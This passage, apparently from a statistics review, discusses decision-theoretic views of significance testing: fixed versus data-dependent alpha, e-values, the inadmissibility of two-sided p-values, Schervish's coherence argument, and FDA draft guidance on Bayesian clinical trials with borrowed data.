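| 9 | 0.55 | 0.088 | 1.5 | 0.067 |
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.0004 | 1/72 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1/(3.7 × 10¹⁴) | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

At the cut-off, BF10 equals the cost ratio times the prior odds of H0. With even prior odds, a researcher who uses the 5% test with four measurements is therefore acting as if a false rejection were 3.6 times as bad as a false acceptance, but with 25 measurements, as if a false acceptance were 72 times as bad as a false rejection. With 100 measurements, the test can reject H0 when the data favour H0 by more than 10¹⁴ to 1. Moving that cut-off to 0.5 would reduce the Type I error rate from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 3.5 million, and β would be equally small.

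We can also criticise a fixed α without using a prior. Suppose a study is equally likely to get 4 or 25 volunteers. A researcher who tests at the 5% level in either case has an overall Type I error rate of 5% and misses 18% of real effects. If the researcher instead uses α = 0.09 with 4 volunteers and α = 0.01 with 25, the overall Type I error rate is still 5%, but only 13% of real effects are missed. Always testing at 5% is therefore inadmissible, although each of the two 5% tests is admissible on its own.

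Neyman and Pearson never recommended a standard significance level, so this is an objection to a convention and not to their theory. A frequentist can also say that a test should have the right error rate for the sample actually collected, as in Cox's example of the two instruments. But that principle doesn't require the rate to be the same for every sample size.

The 10¹⁴ depends on H1 allowing only one value, which is unusual. A sample mean of 0.16 from 100 measurements is 1.6 standard errors from 0 and more than 8 from 1. Most researchers would conclude that the effect is small or absent, and few would conclude that the mean is 1. If H1 instead has a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the same data favour H0 by only 2.6 to 1. The conflict is much milder in this case, but it grows with the sample size, as in the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

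### Positive, negative or no claim

Decision theory does not always lead to Bayes factors. Researchers usually report the direction of an effect when the result is significant, and often reserve judgement when it is not. Rice and Krakauer (2023), in *Three-Decision Methods*, analyse this as a choice between claiming that θ is above zero, claiming that it is below zero, and making no claim. John Tukey thought this three-way choice a "sensible formulation" of significance tests.

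In the simplest version, a claim with the wrong sign costs 1, a claim with the right sign costs nothing, and making no claim costs α/2. With α = 0.05, a wrong claim is therefore 40 times as costly as no claim. The posterior expected losses are:

- for claiming a positive effect, the posterior probability that θ is below zero;
- for claiming a negative effect, the posterior probability that θ is above zero;
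- for making no claim, α/2.

The best decision is to claim the more probable sign if the probability of the other sign is below α/2, and otherwise to make no claim. Twice the probability of the less probable sign is a Bayesian version of the two-sided p-value. For a normal mean with a flat prior the two are equal, so with α = 0.05 the Bayes rule matches the usual two-sided 5% test. When z = 2.3, for example, the probability of a negative effect is 0.011, so claiming a positive effect has an expected loss of 0.011, compared with 0.025 for making no claim.

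Rice and Krakauer also give a problem in which the best decision is to report the p-value itself. The researcher chooses a direction and a positive number a, and the loss is √a if the direction is right and √a + 2/√a if it is wrong. If the chosen direction has probability q of being wrong, the expected loss is √a + 2q/√a, which is lowest when a = 2q. For the more probable direction, 2q is twice the smaller tail area, so the two-sided p-value is a Bayes rule here, although it can still be a poor estimate of whether H0 is true.

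These tests avoid the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox because the prior has no lump of probability at zero. Rice and Krakauer assume that θ cannot plausibly be exactly zero. If θ could be zero, and any claim about its sign were wrong in that case, the three-way choice would give a different answer. With Jeffreys's prior and z = 2.3, a claim of a positive effect would be wrong with a probability of at least 0.28, far above 0.025, so the researcher should make no claim.

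In the three-way version, some experiments are not worth analysing. Rice and Krakauer call a test futile if its risk is higher than α/2, the risk of ignoring the data and making no claim. For the 5% z-test, this happens when power is below about 12%. With ten measurements and a true effect of 0.1σ, 6% of experiments give a significant result, and nearly a fifth of those results have the wrong sign. At 80% power, the risk is about 0.005, a fifth of the risk of making no claim, which gives a justification for the usual power target in terms of expected loss.

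Some statisticians have dismissed the three-way choice as impractical. It also doesn't help someone who has to act, such as a company that must develop a drug or drop it. Bonnett (2018), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Hypothesis and Significance Testing*, concludes that the common testing methods answer different questions and can each be useful.

### What if nobody knows the costs?

A company deciding about its own drug can estimate its costs, but a scientist who publishes a result does not know who will use it or for what. Fisher made this objection in 1955, arguing that nobody can foresee the consequences of making a scientific advance this year instead of later, and that scientific inference therefore does not use cost functions.

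One reply is that the scientist can report the Bayes factor and let readers judge how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose a study finds a BF10 of 8.1. A doctor choosing between two cheap and harmless treatments might have a threshold of 1 and act on the result. A health service that puts the odds at 2 to 1 against the treatment working, and considers a false rejection of the null hypothesis five times as bad as a false acceptance, has a threshold of 10 and should wait for more data.

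The Bayesian's decision is optimal even if the costs depend on the data. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. The Bayesian minimises the expected loss separately for each data set, so it does not matter how the costs for that data set arose. But the decision is optimal only on average over the prior. A reader who rejects the scientist's prior under H1 can't use the reported Bayes factor and gets no prior-free guarantee about the Type I error rate.

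Grünwald looks for a guarantee that doesn't depend on a prior. He gives the example of a company that finds two 15-year-old studies of a medication. Both rejected "no efficacy" at α = 0.05, with p-values below 0.01. The medication was too expensive to produce at the time, but a technological breakthrough has since made it much cheaper, and the company would now go ahead if the studies had used an α below 0.01. Under Neyman's theory, the company can't treat the p-values as if they had, because the guarantee applies only to the α that the researchers set in advance.

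Grünwald restates Neyman's theory in terms of losses. Suppose a false rejection at level α brings a loss of 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level and 100 at the 1% level. A level-α test falsely rejects with probability at most α, so for every α its risk (expected loss) under H0 is at most α × 1/α = 1. Actions with worse consequences therefore need a smaller α.

Another reason to measure errors relative to α is that the same absolute excess is proportionally larger when α is small. An error rate of 0.02 at a stated level of 0.01 is twice as high as it should be, while 0.11 at a stated level of 0.10 is only 10% too high. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) therefore measures the distortion by the ratio of the error rate to α.

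Now suppose that health officials can choose between doing nothing and three vaccination campaigns of increasing size. If the vaccine doesn't work, the campaigns cost 20, 100 and 500. The officials pick the largest campaign whose cost is no more than 1/p. If H0 is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so their average loss is

(0.05 − 0.01) × 20 + (0.01 − 0.002) × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6

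The risk is 2.6, above the limit of 1, although each campaign on its own would have met the limit. Each further campaign that costs five times as much as the last adds another 0.8, so the risk can grow without bound.

In the extreme case, a researcher always sets α equal to the observed p-value, so the loss from a false rejection is 1/p. The p-values between 0.01 and 0.1 contribute 2.3 to the average loss, and those between 0.001 and 0.01 contribute another 2.3. Each further factor of ten adds the same amount, so the expected loss is infinite.

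Using only standard thresholds reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Choosing alpha post hoc* (2024) examines researchers who choose between standard thresholds after seeing the data, and measures the result by the average of 1/α over rejections, counting zero when there is no rejection. This average should be at most 1. It is 0.8 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.7 for the common practice of reporting the strictest of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 that the result meets.

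### Tests that allow any α

Grünwald replaces 1/p with an e-value, such as the Bayes factor against a point null with a proper prior fixed in advance. The officials take the largest action whose loss under H0 is no more than the e-value. The e-value averages at most 1 under H0, so their risk under H0 is also at most 1. This holds no matter who sets the losses, even if that person has seen the data.

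The rule based on Bayes factors is much more cautious than the one based on p-values. When z = 2.9, 1/p is about 268, so the p-value rule would allow the campaign that costs 100. BF10 is 8.1, so the Bayes factor rule wouldn't allow even the smallest campaign.

The limit of 1 is only a choice of units. Grünwald suggests setting it to the loss from doing nothing when H0 is false. The officials then act when BF10 is at least the loss from a false rejection divided by the loss from a false acceptance. This is the Bayesian threshold with even prior odds, but the two rules are justified differently. The Bayesian rule minimises expected loss if the prior is right, while the e-value rule limits the expected loss under H0 even if the prior under H1 is badly wrong.

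A p-value is still safe to use if there are only two actions and the costs don't depend on the data. If the breakthrough in producing the medication was unrelated to the trial results, the company can use the old p-values with its new costs. But the company may be unable to tell whether it was unrelated, because promising trial results can attract investment in cheaper production, which would make the costs depend on the p-values.

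The extra protection requires more data. For a one-sided test of a normal mean with 80% power, Grünwald reports that a well-designed e-value needs about 1.75 times as many observations as the most powerful test, though stopping early can reduce that number. An ordinary p-value converted into an e-value needs about three times as many. A 95% confidence interval that remains valid when the losses depend on the data extends about 2.72 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

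Chugg and colleagues ask which tests are admissible when α can depend on the data. They require a test's risk under H0 to be at most 1, whatever the costs. Among the tests that meet this requirement, one is inadmissible if another never has a higher expected loss under H1 and sometimes has a lower one. For two simple hypotheses and continuous data, they prove that every admissible test without randomisation rejects H0 when some e-value is at least as large as the cost of a false rejection.

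Comparing the tests at each fixed cost shows exactly which e-values qualify. The e-value must average exactly 1 under H0, must rise with the likelihood ratio, and can only be zero or one of the possible costs. When only one cost is possible, these conditions leave only the Neyman–Pearson test. When every positive cost is possible, the likelihood ratio itself qualifies. A scientist can then publish the likelihood ratio, and readers can reject H0 at whatever level suits them.

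As with Wald's theorem, though, admissible tests can be poor. An e-value that equals 20 when p is at most 0.05, and zero otherwise, also meets the conditions. It reproduces the ordinary 5% test, but it never justifies an action with a loss above 20, however strong the data are. If the tests must also perform well when the losses depend on the data, Chugg and colleagues find that almost any e-value with an average of exactly 1 is admissible, including one designed for the wrong alternative. They call these results "disappointingly liberal".

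Their framework also replaces an error rate with an average loss. They argue that decision theorists have always worked with expected loss, and that people misunderstand error rates anyway. But an average loss of 1 could mean a loss of 500 in one case out of 500, and an organisation that could not survive that loss needs more protection. The guarantee also doesn't show how many rejections are mistaken. Grünwald warns that among studies whose e-values allow rejection at the 1% level, more than 1% of the rejections may be wrong.

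Some analyses have no practical e-value yet, including most logistic regressions outside randomised trials. For these, *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) offers a partial remedy by constructing confidence intervals, p-values and tests that allow α to depend on the data. These methods use the large-sample approximations on which most applied statistics already relies.

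## In what sense are p-values inadmissible?

A test at the 5% level treats a p-value of 0.04 and a p-value of 0.000001 alike, as Chugg and colleagues point out. Many researchers therefore read the p-value itself as a graded measure of how much to doubt H0. A test or a confidence interval is either right or wrong, so we can count its mistakes, but Berger and Sellke asked in 1987, "how would one measure the performance of P values?" (quoted by Mayo (2014) in *Are P Values Error Probabilities?*).

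In *Estimation of Accuracy in Testing*, Hwang, Casella and colleagues (1992) treated the p-value as an estimate of whether H0 is true and asked whether some other estimate has lower risk.

### The theorem

The truth indicator is 1 if H0 is true and 0 if it is false. The loss from reporting a number p is the squared difference between p and the indicator. Reporting 0.3 gives a loss of 0.49 if H0 is true and 0.09 if it is false. Risk is again the loss averaged over the data that a given θ would produce, and an estimate is inadmissible if another one dominates it.

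The theorem covers exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the normal, binomial, Poisson and gamma. It assumes that the parameter can take any value the family allows. Under squared error, the p-value is typically admissible for a one-sided H0, such as θ ≤ 0, and typically inadmissible for a two-sided H0, meaning a single point or an interval with alternatives on both sides.

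Hwang and Pemantle (1997), in *Estimating the Truth Indicator Function of a Statistical Hypothesis*, think this resolves the 1987 controversy "to some extent". Berger and Sellke had criticised p-values for point nulls, while Casella and Roger Berger had defended them for one-sided hypotheses. The theorem also separates point nulls from one-sided hypotheses.

Suppose x is one normal observation with mean θ and standard deviation 1, such as a sample mean measured in standard errors. If θ is exactly zero, the two-sided p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The right answer is 1, so the risk is the average of (1 − p)², which is 1/3. If θ is very close to zero but not equal to it, the p-value has almost the same distribution, but the right answer is 0. The risk is then the average of p², which is also almost exactly 1/3.

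Someone who always answers one half, ignoring the data, has a risk of 1/4 whether or not H0 is true. The p-value has a higher risk than that when H0 is true, and also when the true effect is smaller than about 0.8 standard errors.

When a point null is true, the p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at every sample size, so more data do not make it a better estimate of the truth indicator. *Coherent frequentism* (2009) therefore argues that the p-value is unsuitable for this purpose and favors a measure that converges to 1 when the hypothesis is true. A posterior probability can do this, and its risk when H0 is true is about 0.003 with 10,000 measurements, prior odds of 1 and the normal prior of standard deviation σ used earlier.

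### Why the two-sided p-value fails

The proof starts from a description of every admissible estimate, which Hwang and Pemantle credit to the 1992 paper. It resembles Wald's complete class theorem. The statistician spreads weights over the parameter values in H0 and over those in H1, then averages the likelihood under each hypothesis using those weights. Every admissible estimate has the form

weighted likelihood under H0 ÷ (weighted likelihood under H0 + weighted likelihood under H1)

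This is a posterior probability of H0, with two relaxations. The weights under H1 may have an infinite total, as a flat prior does, which makes the estimate "generalised Bayes". The estimate may also be zero for all data outside some interval, which makes it "modified".

The two-sided p-value for a normal mean can't take this form, and its value at x = 0 is enough to show it.

1. The p-value is above zero for every x, so it never uses the switch to zero.
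2. At x = 0 the p-value is 1. The formula gives 1 only if the weighted likelihood under H1 is zero there.
3. Every possible θ gives x = 0 some probability density. The weighted likelihood under H1 can be zero at that point only if the weights under H1 are all zero.
4. With no weight on H1, the formula gives 1 for every x, and the p-value does not.

The p-value and the formula both change continuously with x, so their disagreement at x = 0 extends to nearby values and matters even though x = 0 has probability zero. The argument also works when H0 is an interval, because the p-value is then 1 at the interval's midpoint. An observation exactly on the null value can't rule out a small effect, so it shouldn't make anyone who thinks an effect is possible certain that there is none.

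For normal data and H0: θ ≤ 0, the one-sided p-value is admissible. It equals the posterior probability of H0 under a flat prior, so it is a generalised Bayes estimate. Some generalised Bayes estimates are inadmissible, but this one minimises the risk integrated over all values of θ, and the integral is finite (0.56). Any estimate with risk no higher anywhere and lower somewhere would have a smaller integral, which is impossible.

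A p-value can equal 1 and still be admissible. Hwang and Pemantle also treat gamma distributions, which include waiting times. Suppose a single wait of length t tests the hypothesis H0 that the mean wait θ is at most 1. The p-value e^(−t) is admissible, although it equals 1 when t is zero. It is the posterior probability of H0 under a prior proportional to 1/θ. That prior puts infinite weight on very short mean waits, so the posterior probability of H0 approaches 1 as t approaches zero.

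The one-sided result also fails when researchers know a limit on the parameter. *Modified p-values for one-sided testing in restricted parameter spaces* (Wang, 2007) gives the example of Taiwanese civil servants, whose mean retirement age can safely be assumed to lie between 50 and 65 because of pension rules and retirement law. Five retirees have an average age of 54, and H0 is that the mean is at most 51. The ordinary p-value is 0.229. This equals the posterior probability of H0 under a flat prior on all means, including those below 50 that the assumption rules out. Wang proves that the ordinary p-value is inadmissible with such a bound, and proposes using the posterior probability of H0 under a flat prior limited to the allowed range, which is 0.081 here.

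Wang's replacement is a better estimate of the truth, but it lacks the p-value's error guarantee. Suppose there are five retirees and the true mean is exactly 52, so the hypothesis that the mean is at most 52 is true. A researcher who rejected this hypothesis whenever Wang's number fell below 0.05 would wrongly reject it about 7% of the time.

### The weather forecaster

Squared error is only one way to penalise a wrong estimate, so a theorem that held only for squared error would be of limited interest. Hwang and Pemantle therefore asked which penalties are reasonable. They imagined a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain and is then penalised according to the forecast and whether it rains.

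Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 30%. Under squared error, a forecast a has an expected penalty of 0.3(1 − a)² + 0.7a², which is lowest at a = 0.3. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, its expected value would be 0.3(1 − a) + 0.7a, or 0.3 + 0.4a, and the forecaster would do best to forecast no chance of rain. A loss function is proper if an honest forecast always has the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse.

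The simplest proper losses come from a single decision. Someone who loses 5 by getting wet without an umbrella and 1.25 by carrying one for nothing should take it whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 20%. Hwang and Pemantle state without proof that every proper loss is a weighted sum of such decision losses, over thresholds between 0 and 1. Squared error gives the most weight to thresholds near one half. The logarithmic loss, which is infinite when a forecast made with certainty is wrong, weights all thresholds equally.

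In hypothesis testing, each threshold corresponds to a different ratio between the losses from false rejection and false acceptance. A proper loss therefore measures how well a reported number would guide a population of readers who weigh these errors differently but all treat the number as the probability of H0.

Within exponential families whose natural parameter can be any real number, an estimate that is admissible under squared error is also admissible under every bounded, strictly proper loss. Conversely, an estimate that is inadmissible under squared error is inadmissible under any proper loss that changes smoothly with the estimate and is never flat. To prove the second result, suppose q has lower risk than p under squared error. Because squared error is convex, a small step from p towards q lowers the expected loss. At any given estimate, the slope of another proper loss is the slope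 of squared error multiplied by a factor that is the same whether H0 is true or false. If each step is divided by this factor and all the steps are small enough, the new estimate has lower risk than p under the other loss too.

The theorem does not cover losses built on a single threshold, because they are constant on either side of it. It therefore does not apply to someone who uses a p-value only to check whether it is below 0.05.

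### An estimate that beats the p-value

The proof of inadmissibility shows that a better estimate exists but doesn't construct one. Hwang and Pemantle found one by searching among priors. Their prior puts a weight of 1 on θ = 0 and has density 0.5θ² − 1.004 wherever that is positive, which is beyond about 1.4 standard errors on either side of zero. The density grows without limit, so the prior is very far from a probability distribution.

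The table compares the risks. The last column gives the posterior probability of H0 for ten measurements, assuming even prior odds and the normal prior of standard deviation σ.

| True effect, in standard errors | Two-sided p-value | Hwang and Pemantle's estimate | Posterior probability, normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 0.13 |
| Just off 0 | 0.333 | 0.289 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.223 | 0.198 | 0.38 |
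| 2 | 0.0675 | 0.0634 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.0096 | 0.0095 | 0.058 |
| 3.5 | 0.00277 | 0.00275 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.000024 | 0.000021 | 0.0008 |

The estimate improves on the p-value by about 13% for tiny effects and 11% at one standard error, but by only about 1% at 3.5 standard errors. A second version, with density 0.7θ² − 1.95, has a risk of 0.300 for tiny effects and is at least 2.5% better than the p-value at every non-zero effect. Hwang and Pemantle obtained these results by numerical integration and knew of no analytic proof that either estimate dominates the p-value. The theorem does not depend on these calculations.

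The dominating estimate in the theorem does not support the complaint that p-values exaggerate the evidence against H0.

| z | Two-sided p-value | Hwang and Pemantle's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1.96 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| 2.3 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| 2.9 | 0.0037 | 0.0016 |

For results that are borderline significant or stronger, the better estimate is even smaller than the p-value. At z = 2.3 it is 0.012, while the posterior probability of H0 with Jeffreys's prior was 0.28. The correction that matters most to the theorem is for results at the other end, where the p-value reaches 1, which as an estimate would mean that H0 is certainly true.

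The estimate has to be this small because a dominating estimate must have risk no higher than the p-value's at every θ, including very large ones. For large x the p-value is close to 2φ(x)/x, where φ is the normal density. A posterior probability of H0 can be that small only if the weighted likelihood under H1 is at least about x/2. Under a proper prior, the weighted likelihood falls towards zero as x grows, so the posterior probability eventually exceeds the p-value and its risk is higher when the effect is very large. The 1992 paper had already used the size of the tails to show that no proper Bayes estimate dominates the p-value.

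As the last column of the first table shows, the posterior probability is a much better estimate than the p-value when H0 is exactly true and a worse one at every other value in the table. Averaged over its own prior, the posterior has a risk of 0.16, compared with 0.22 for the p-value. So a Bayesian who believes the prior has good reason to prefer the posterior, but can't tell a sceptic that it is better whatever the true value is. Any frequentist should accept that the p-value is inadmissible, but the estimates that dominate it are not the ones Bayesians recommend.

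### Is a p-value an estimate of anything?

Defenders of the p-value can answer that it should not be scored this way, since Fisher never offered it as the probability of H0. Casella and Berger, in their 1987 rejoinder, regard it as at best a summary of the evidence against H0. Mayo finds it puzzling that a method that can assess how well tested a hypothesis is should be held to the standard of one that can only compare hypotheses.

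Part of this defence is clearly correct. The rule "reject H0 if p is at most 0.05" uses the p-value only to check which side of a cutoff the data fall on. Hwang and Pemantle's estimate falls steadily as |z| rises, just as the p-value does, so rejecting when the estimate is at most 0.036 is the same test with the same 5% error rate. The theorem shows that we can attach better numbers to the results, but it doesn't change their order. It is also no objection to the two-sided z-test, which has the highest average power of any 5% test under any symmetric prior.

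But people do use the p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true. Sellke and colleagues give this misreading as a reason for their calibration, and Hwang and Pemantle say it is not unusual, especially when the p-value is small. *Small-scale inference* (2011) deliberately interprets the p-value this way, using it to estimate the truth indicator instead of giving a verdict of 0 or 1. It cites the 1992 paper for the claim that the p-value can dominate such verdicts.

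In the normal example, the p-value does not quite dominate the verdict of a 5% test. A test that reports 0 when it rejects and 1 otherwise has a risk of only 0.05 when H0 is true, against 0.333 for the p-value. When there is a real effect, the p-value has a much lower risk than the verdict. The risks are 0.223 and 0.83 for an effect of one standard error, and 0.0096 and 0.15 for an effect of three. Someone who insists on reading a test result as a statement about whether H0 is true would usually do better with the p-value than with "significant" or "not significant", even though the p-value is inadmissible.

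Shi and Yin (2018), in *P-value*, defend the Bayesian reading. They split the point null into two one-sided hypotheses and define a "two-sided posterior probability" that matches the two-sided p-value. Under a flat prior, this is twice the probability of the less probable sign, the quantity in Rice and Krakauer's three-way choice. It measures doubt about the direction of the effect, so it reaches 1 at z = 0, where the two directions are equally probable. It is not the probability that θ = 0, which is zero under a flat prior. A reader who takes it for the probability of "no effect" is making the error penalised in the theorem.

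So the theorem applies to a reader who takes a p-value of 0.02 to mean a 2% chance that H0 is true. Defenders of p-values who reject this reading need to explain what the difference between 0.02 and 0.04 means when both are below α. They usually reply that the smaller p-value indicates stronger evidence against H0, or less support for it.

### A wider hypothesis with a smaller p-value

Schervish (1996), in *P Values*, tested that reply against the requirement that if one hypothesis implies another, the data should support the second at least as much as the first. For example, any support for "the mean is between 1 and 2" is also support for "the mean is between 0 and 3". Schervish calls a measure of support coherent if it always meets this requirement.

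A measure of support should never favor a hypothesis over a wider one that contains it, but p-values can do this. Suppose x = 2.18, with a standard deviation of 1. The standard test gives a p-value of 0.0502 for the hypothesis that θ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and 0.0498 for the wider hypothesis that θ lies between −0.82 and 0.52. A researcher who tested both at the 5% level would conclude that θ is outside the wider interval but could not rule out that it is inside the narrower one.

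When x lies above the middle of the interval, the p-value is the sum of two tail areas, one for each endpoint. Each is the probability of a result above 2.18 if θ were at that endpoint. Moving the upper endpoint from 0.5 to 0.52 raises its tail area by 0.0020, and moving the lower endpoint from −0.5 to −0.82 reduces its tail area by 0.0023, so the p-value falls. Under a flat prior, the posterior probability of the interval is the upper endpoint's tail area minus the lower one's. It rises from 0.043 for the narrow interval to 0.047 for the wide one, as it should. The two calculations agree only when the lower endpoint goes to minus infinity and its tail area vanishes, which is the one-sided test.

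The differences in this example are tiny, but they can be larger. The p-value for the point θ = 0.5 is 0.093, even though the point lies inside both intervals. One-sided and point nulls also conflict, since "θ = 0" implies "θ ≤ 0" yet has twice its p-value whenever x is positive. Schervish cites a discrimination case against the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond in which the plaintiff's statistical expert had to explain to a judge why the right p-value was the one-sided 0.037 rather than the two-sided 0.074.

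Schervish shows that the p-value changes continuously from point nulls to one-sided nulls, which answers some statisticians' objection that the two are too different to compare. The p-value for an interval null approaches that of a point null as the endpoints move together, and that of a one-sided null as one endpoint goes to infinity. A given p-value therefore has no fixed meaning across hypotheses. With x = 2.7, the p-value is 0.072 for "θ = 0.9" and 0.045 for "θ ≤ 1", although the second hypothesis contains the first.

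A simple fix is to give each hypothesis the highest two-sided p-value of any single point in it. The two intervals above then get 0.093 and 0.097, in the right order. Schervish dismisses this measure because it gives 1 to every interval that contains the observed x, whatever its width. It is indeed nearly useless as a measure of support, but it works better as a measure of conflict, since a value of 0.001 means that every point in the hypothesis fits the data badly. A researcher who wants only to report conflict can use it coherently, though for one-sided hypotheses it doubles the usual p-value.

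Schervish also considers interpreting the p-value as a measure of support that penalizes a hypothesis for including implausible extra values. This interpretation fails for data distributed uniformly between 0 and θ. If the observation x lies below the hypothesized interval for θ, raising the interval's upper end adds values that fit worse, yet the p-value doesn't change.

A journal-club discussion on CTSpedia disputes the requirement itself with a counterexample. It has three possibilities, A, B and C, with prior probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the data are certain under A and C and impossible under B. The data raise the probability of A from 1/4 to 1/3, so they support A. They lower the probability of "A or B" from 1/2 to 1/3, so they count against it, although A implies "A or B". If support means a change in probability, no sensible measure of support can be coherent in Schervish's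 sense.

The counterexample is sound, but Lavine and Schervish show in *Bayes Factors* that Bayes factors have the same flaw. In Lavine's example of plant inheritance, the broader genetic hypothesis had the smaller Bayes factor. A Bayesian can avoid the problem by turning Bayes factors into posterior probabilities, but there is no corresponding step for p-values. For the intervals above, a Bayesian with a flat prior can calculate how probable each hypothesis is after seeing x = 2.18, but the two p-values, 0.0502 and 0.0498, can't be used to rank the hypotheses without a prior.

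## What do drug regulators require of Bayesian tests?

A drug regulator has to approve or reject each drug, so it can't just report a Bayes factor and let readers apply their own priors and loss functions, as a scientist can. Companies also need to know in advance what the regulator will accept. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), almost always expects an ordinary trial to have a one-sided Type I error rate of at most 0.025 across all its primary and secondary questions.

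FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is draft guidance for companies that want to use a Bayesian analysis as the main evidence that a drug works. In a notice, FDA (2026) invited comments until 13 March, and it had not published a final version by October. Such guidance is not binding, but according to Witold, a contributor to Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, companies want it because trials cost so much that they prefer fixed rules to negotiating every decision.

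### Success as a posterior probability

Under the draft, a Bayesian trial usually succeeds if

Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the posterior probability that the company must reach. The company fixes a and c before the trial.

This rule concerns the direction or size of the effect, so the conflict over point nulls doesn't arise. With a flat prior and a = 0, c = 0.975 reproduces the ordinary one-sided 2.5% test. The prior and the choice of c remain in dispute.

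One option is to calibrate c to the Type I error rate. The company sets a to zero, or to a margin if it only has to show that the drug is not much worse than an existing one. It then raises c until a useless drug would succeed in at most 2.5% of trials. For complicated designs, it finds c by simulating many trials. FDA considers calibration suitable when the Bayesian method serves mainly to run an adaptive trial, or when the prior contains no outside information.

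If the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial, the company can instead interpret the posterior probability directly. A 0.98 probability that the drug works means a 0.02 probability that it doesn't, and whether 0.02 is small enough depends on the disease. FDA suggests this approach for trials that deliberately use outside data.

The draft also allows criteria based on benefits and risks. The company can require a benefit large enough to outweigh the drug's known risks, or choose the rule with the lowest expected loss, counting the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from turning down an effective one. The loss can reflect side effects, and more complex criteria can also account for how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist.

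A company can skip calibration only if FDA agrees. The company then reports the trial's performance averaged over a prior, such as the share of successful simulated trials in which the drug really worked. The prior used to simulate the drug's effects can differ from the one in the final analysis, and FDA wants companies to consider pessimistic priors.

Witold was disappointed that calibration was listed first but pleased that decision theory was mentioned at all. He doubted that anyone could design a trial from the single paragraph on it. A reader of the post pointed out that reviewers change and bring their own priors, so the FDA will struggle to treat companies consistently.

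Commenters also wanted to know when calibration is required. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*, reports that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, asked FDA to distinguish cases where it expects calibration from those where it is optional. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2026) made a similar request and stressed the importance of Type I error control in confirmatory trials. The drug company EMD Serono suggested that companies running uncalibrated trials state in advance how often they expect to look at the data.

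Other regulators have published less. According to the health policy institute Duke-Margolis (2026), China's regulator issued guidance on borrowing outside data soon after the FDA's draft, and the European Medicines Agency expects to release a paper on Bayesian methods in 2028.

### Borrowing from earlier trials

Most of the uses FDA lists involve borrowing, which means building the prior from earlier data. A company might test a drug in children after a successful trial in adults. Suppose the adult trial had ten times as many patients and found an effect four standard errors above zero. If the true effect in children equals the effect found in adults, the children's trial will give an average z of only 1.26, and an ordinary 2.5% test will have 24% power.

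The company can raise the power by using the adult result as its prior, usually with a discount factor so that each adult counts as less than one child. The table uses a threshold of c = 0.975, except in the last column.

| Weight of each adult | z needed in children | Type I error rate | Power if children benefit equally | c needed to keep the Type I rate at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 2.5% | 24% | 0.975 |
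| 0.1 | 1.51 | 6.6% | 40% | 0.989 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 19% | 66% | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | −1.52 | 94% | over 99% | 0.9996 |
| 1 | −6.15 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 0.999995 |

If the adult data are not discounted, the drug succeeds unless the children do far worse on it than on the placebo. The FDA warns of this and recommends a prior centred on the adult result but with much more uncertainty.

Even a modest prior in favour of the drug raises the Type I error rate, and strictly controlling that rate cancels the effect of the borrowing. In this model the posterior probability rises with z whatever the prior, so any threshold on the posterior probability is also a threshold on z. Raising c to the value in the last column moves the required z back to 1.96 in every row and the power back to 24%, so the company ends up with the ordinary test.

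FDA describes several priors that borrow less when the children's data disagree with the adults', which limits the error from misleading adult data. But the ordinary one-sided test is already the most powerful 2.5% test against every positive effect, so no rule based on the children's data can have more power at the same Type I rate, whatever prior it uses. A regulator has to accept a higher Type I rate or give up the gain in power.

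FDA accepts the higher rate in some cases, since its usual criterion "may not be applicable or appropriate" when a trial borrows information, according to the draft. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated *C. difficile* infection, after a trial whose main analysis included data from an earlier one. AACR asked for more detail on that case, such as whether the prior described the treatment effect or the separate groups of patients. The American Academy of Pediatrics asked FDA not to treat children as one group, because adult data may be much more relevant to a teenager than to a small child.

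### How far should the error rate be allowed to rise?

Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth, Weru and Kopp-Schneider (2026) propose letting the Type I error rate rise up to a limit when a trial borrows data on untreated patients, and adjusting the decision threshold to respect that limit. In *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, Friede and Röver (2026) question how the proposal measures the error rate.

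Their example has a standard deviation of 1 and corresponds to about 20 patients on the drug, 20 controls and 10 earlier controls. The model assumes that the current and earlier controls have the same true mean. Averaged over everything the model could produce, a rule with c = 0.975 has a Type I error rate of exactly 2.5%, and its power to detect a difference of 0.8 is 79%, compared with 72% without the earlier controls.

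The Type I error rate changes once the earlier data are fixed. If the earlier controls averaged exactly the true mean, the rate is 1.8%. If they averaged 0.32 below it, which is one standard error, the control group looks worse than it should and the rate is 4.3%. At two standard errors below, the rate is 9.3%. A limit on the Type I error rate applies to rates like these, calculated with the earlier data fixed.

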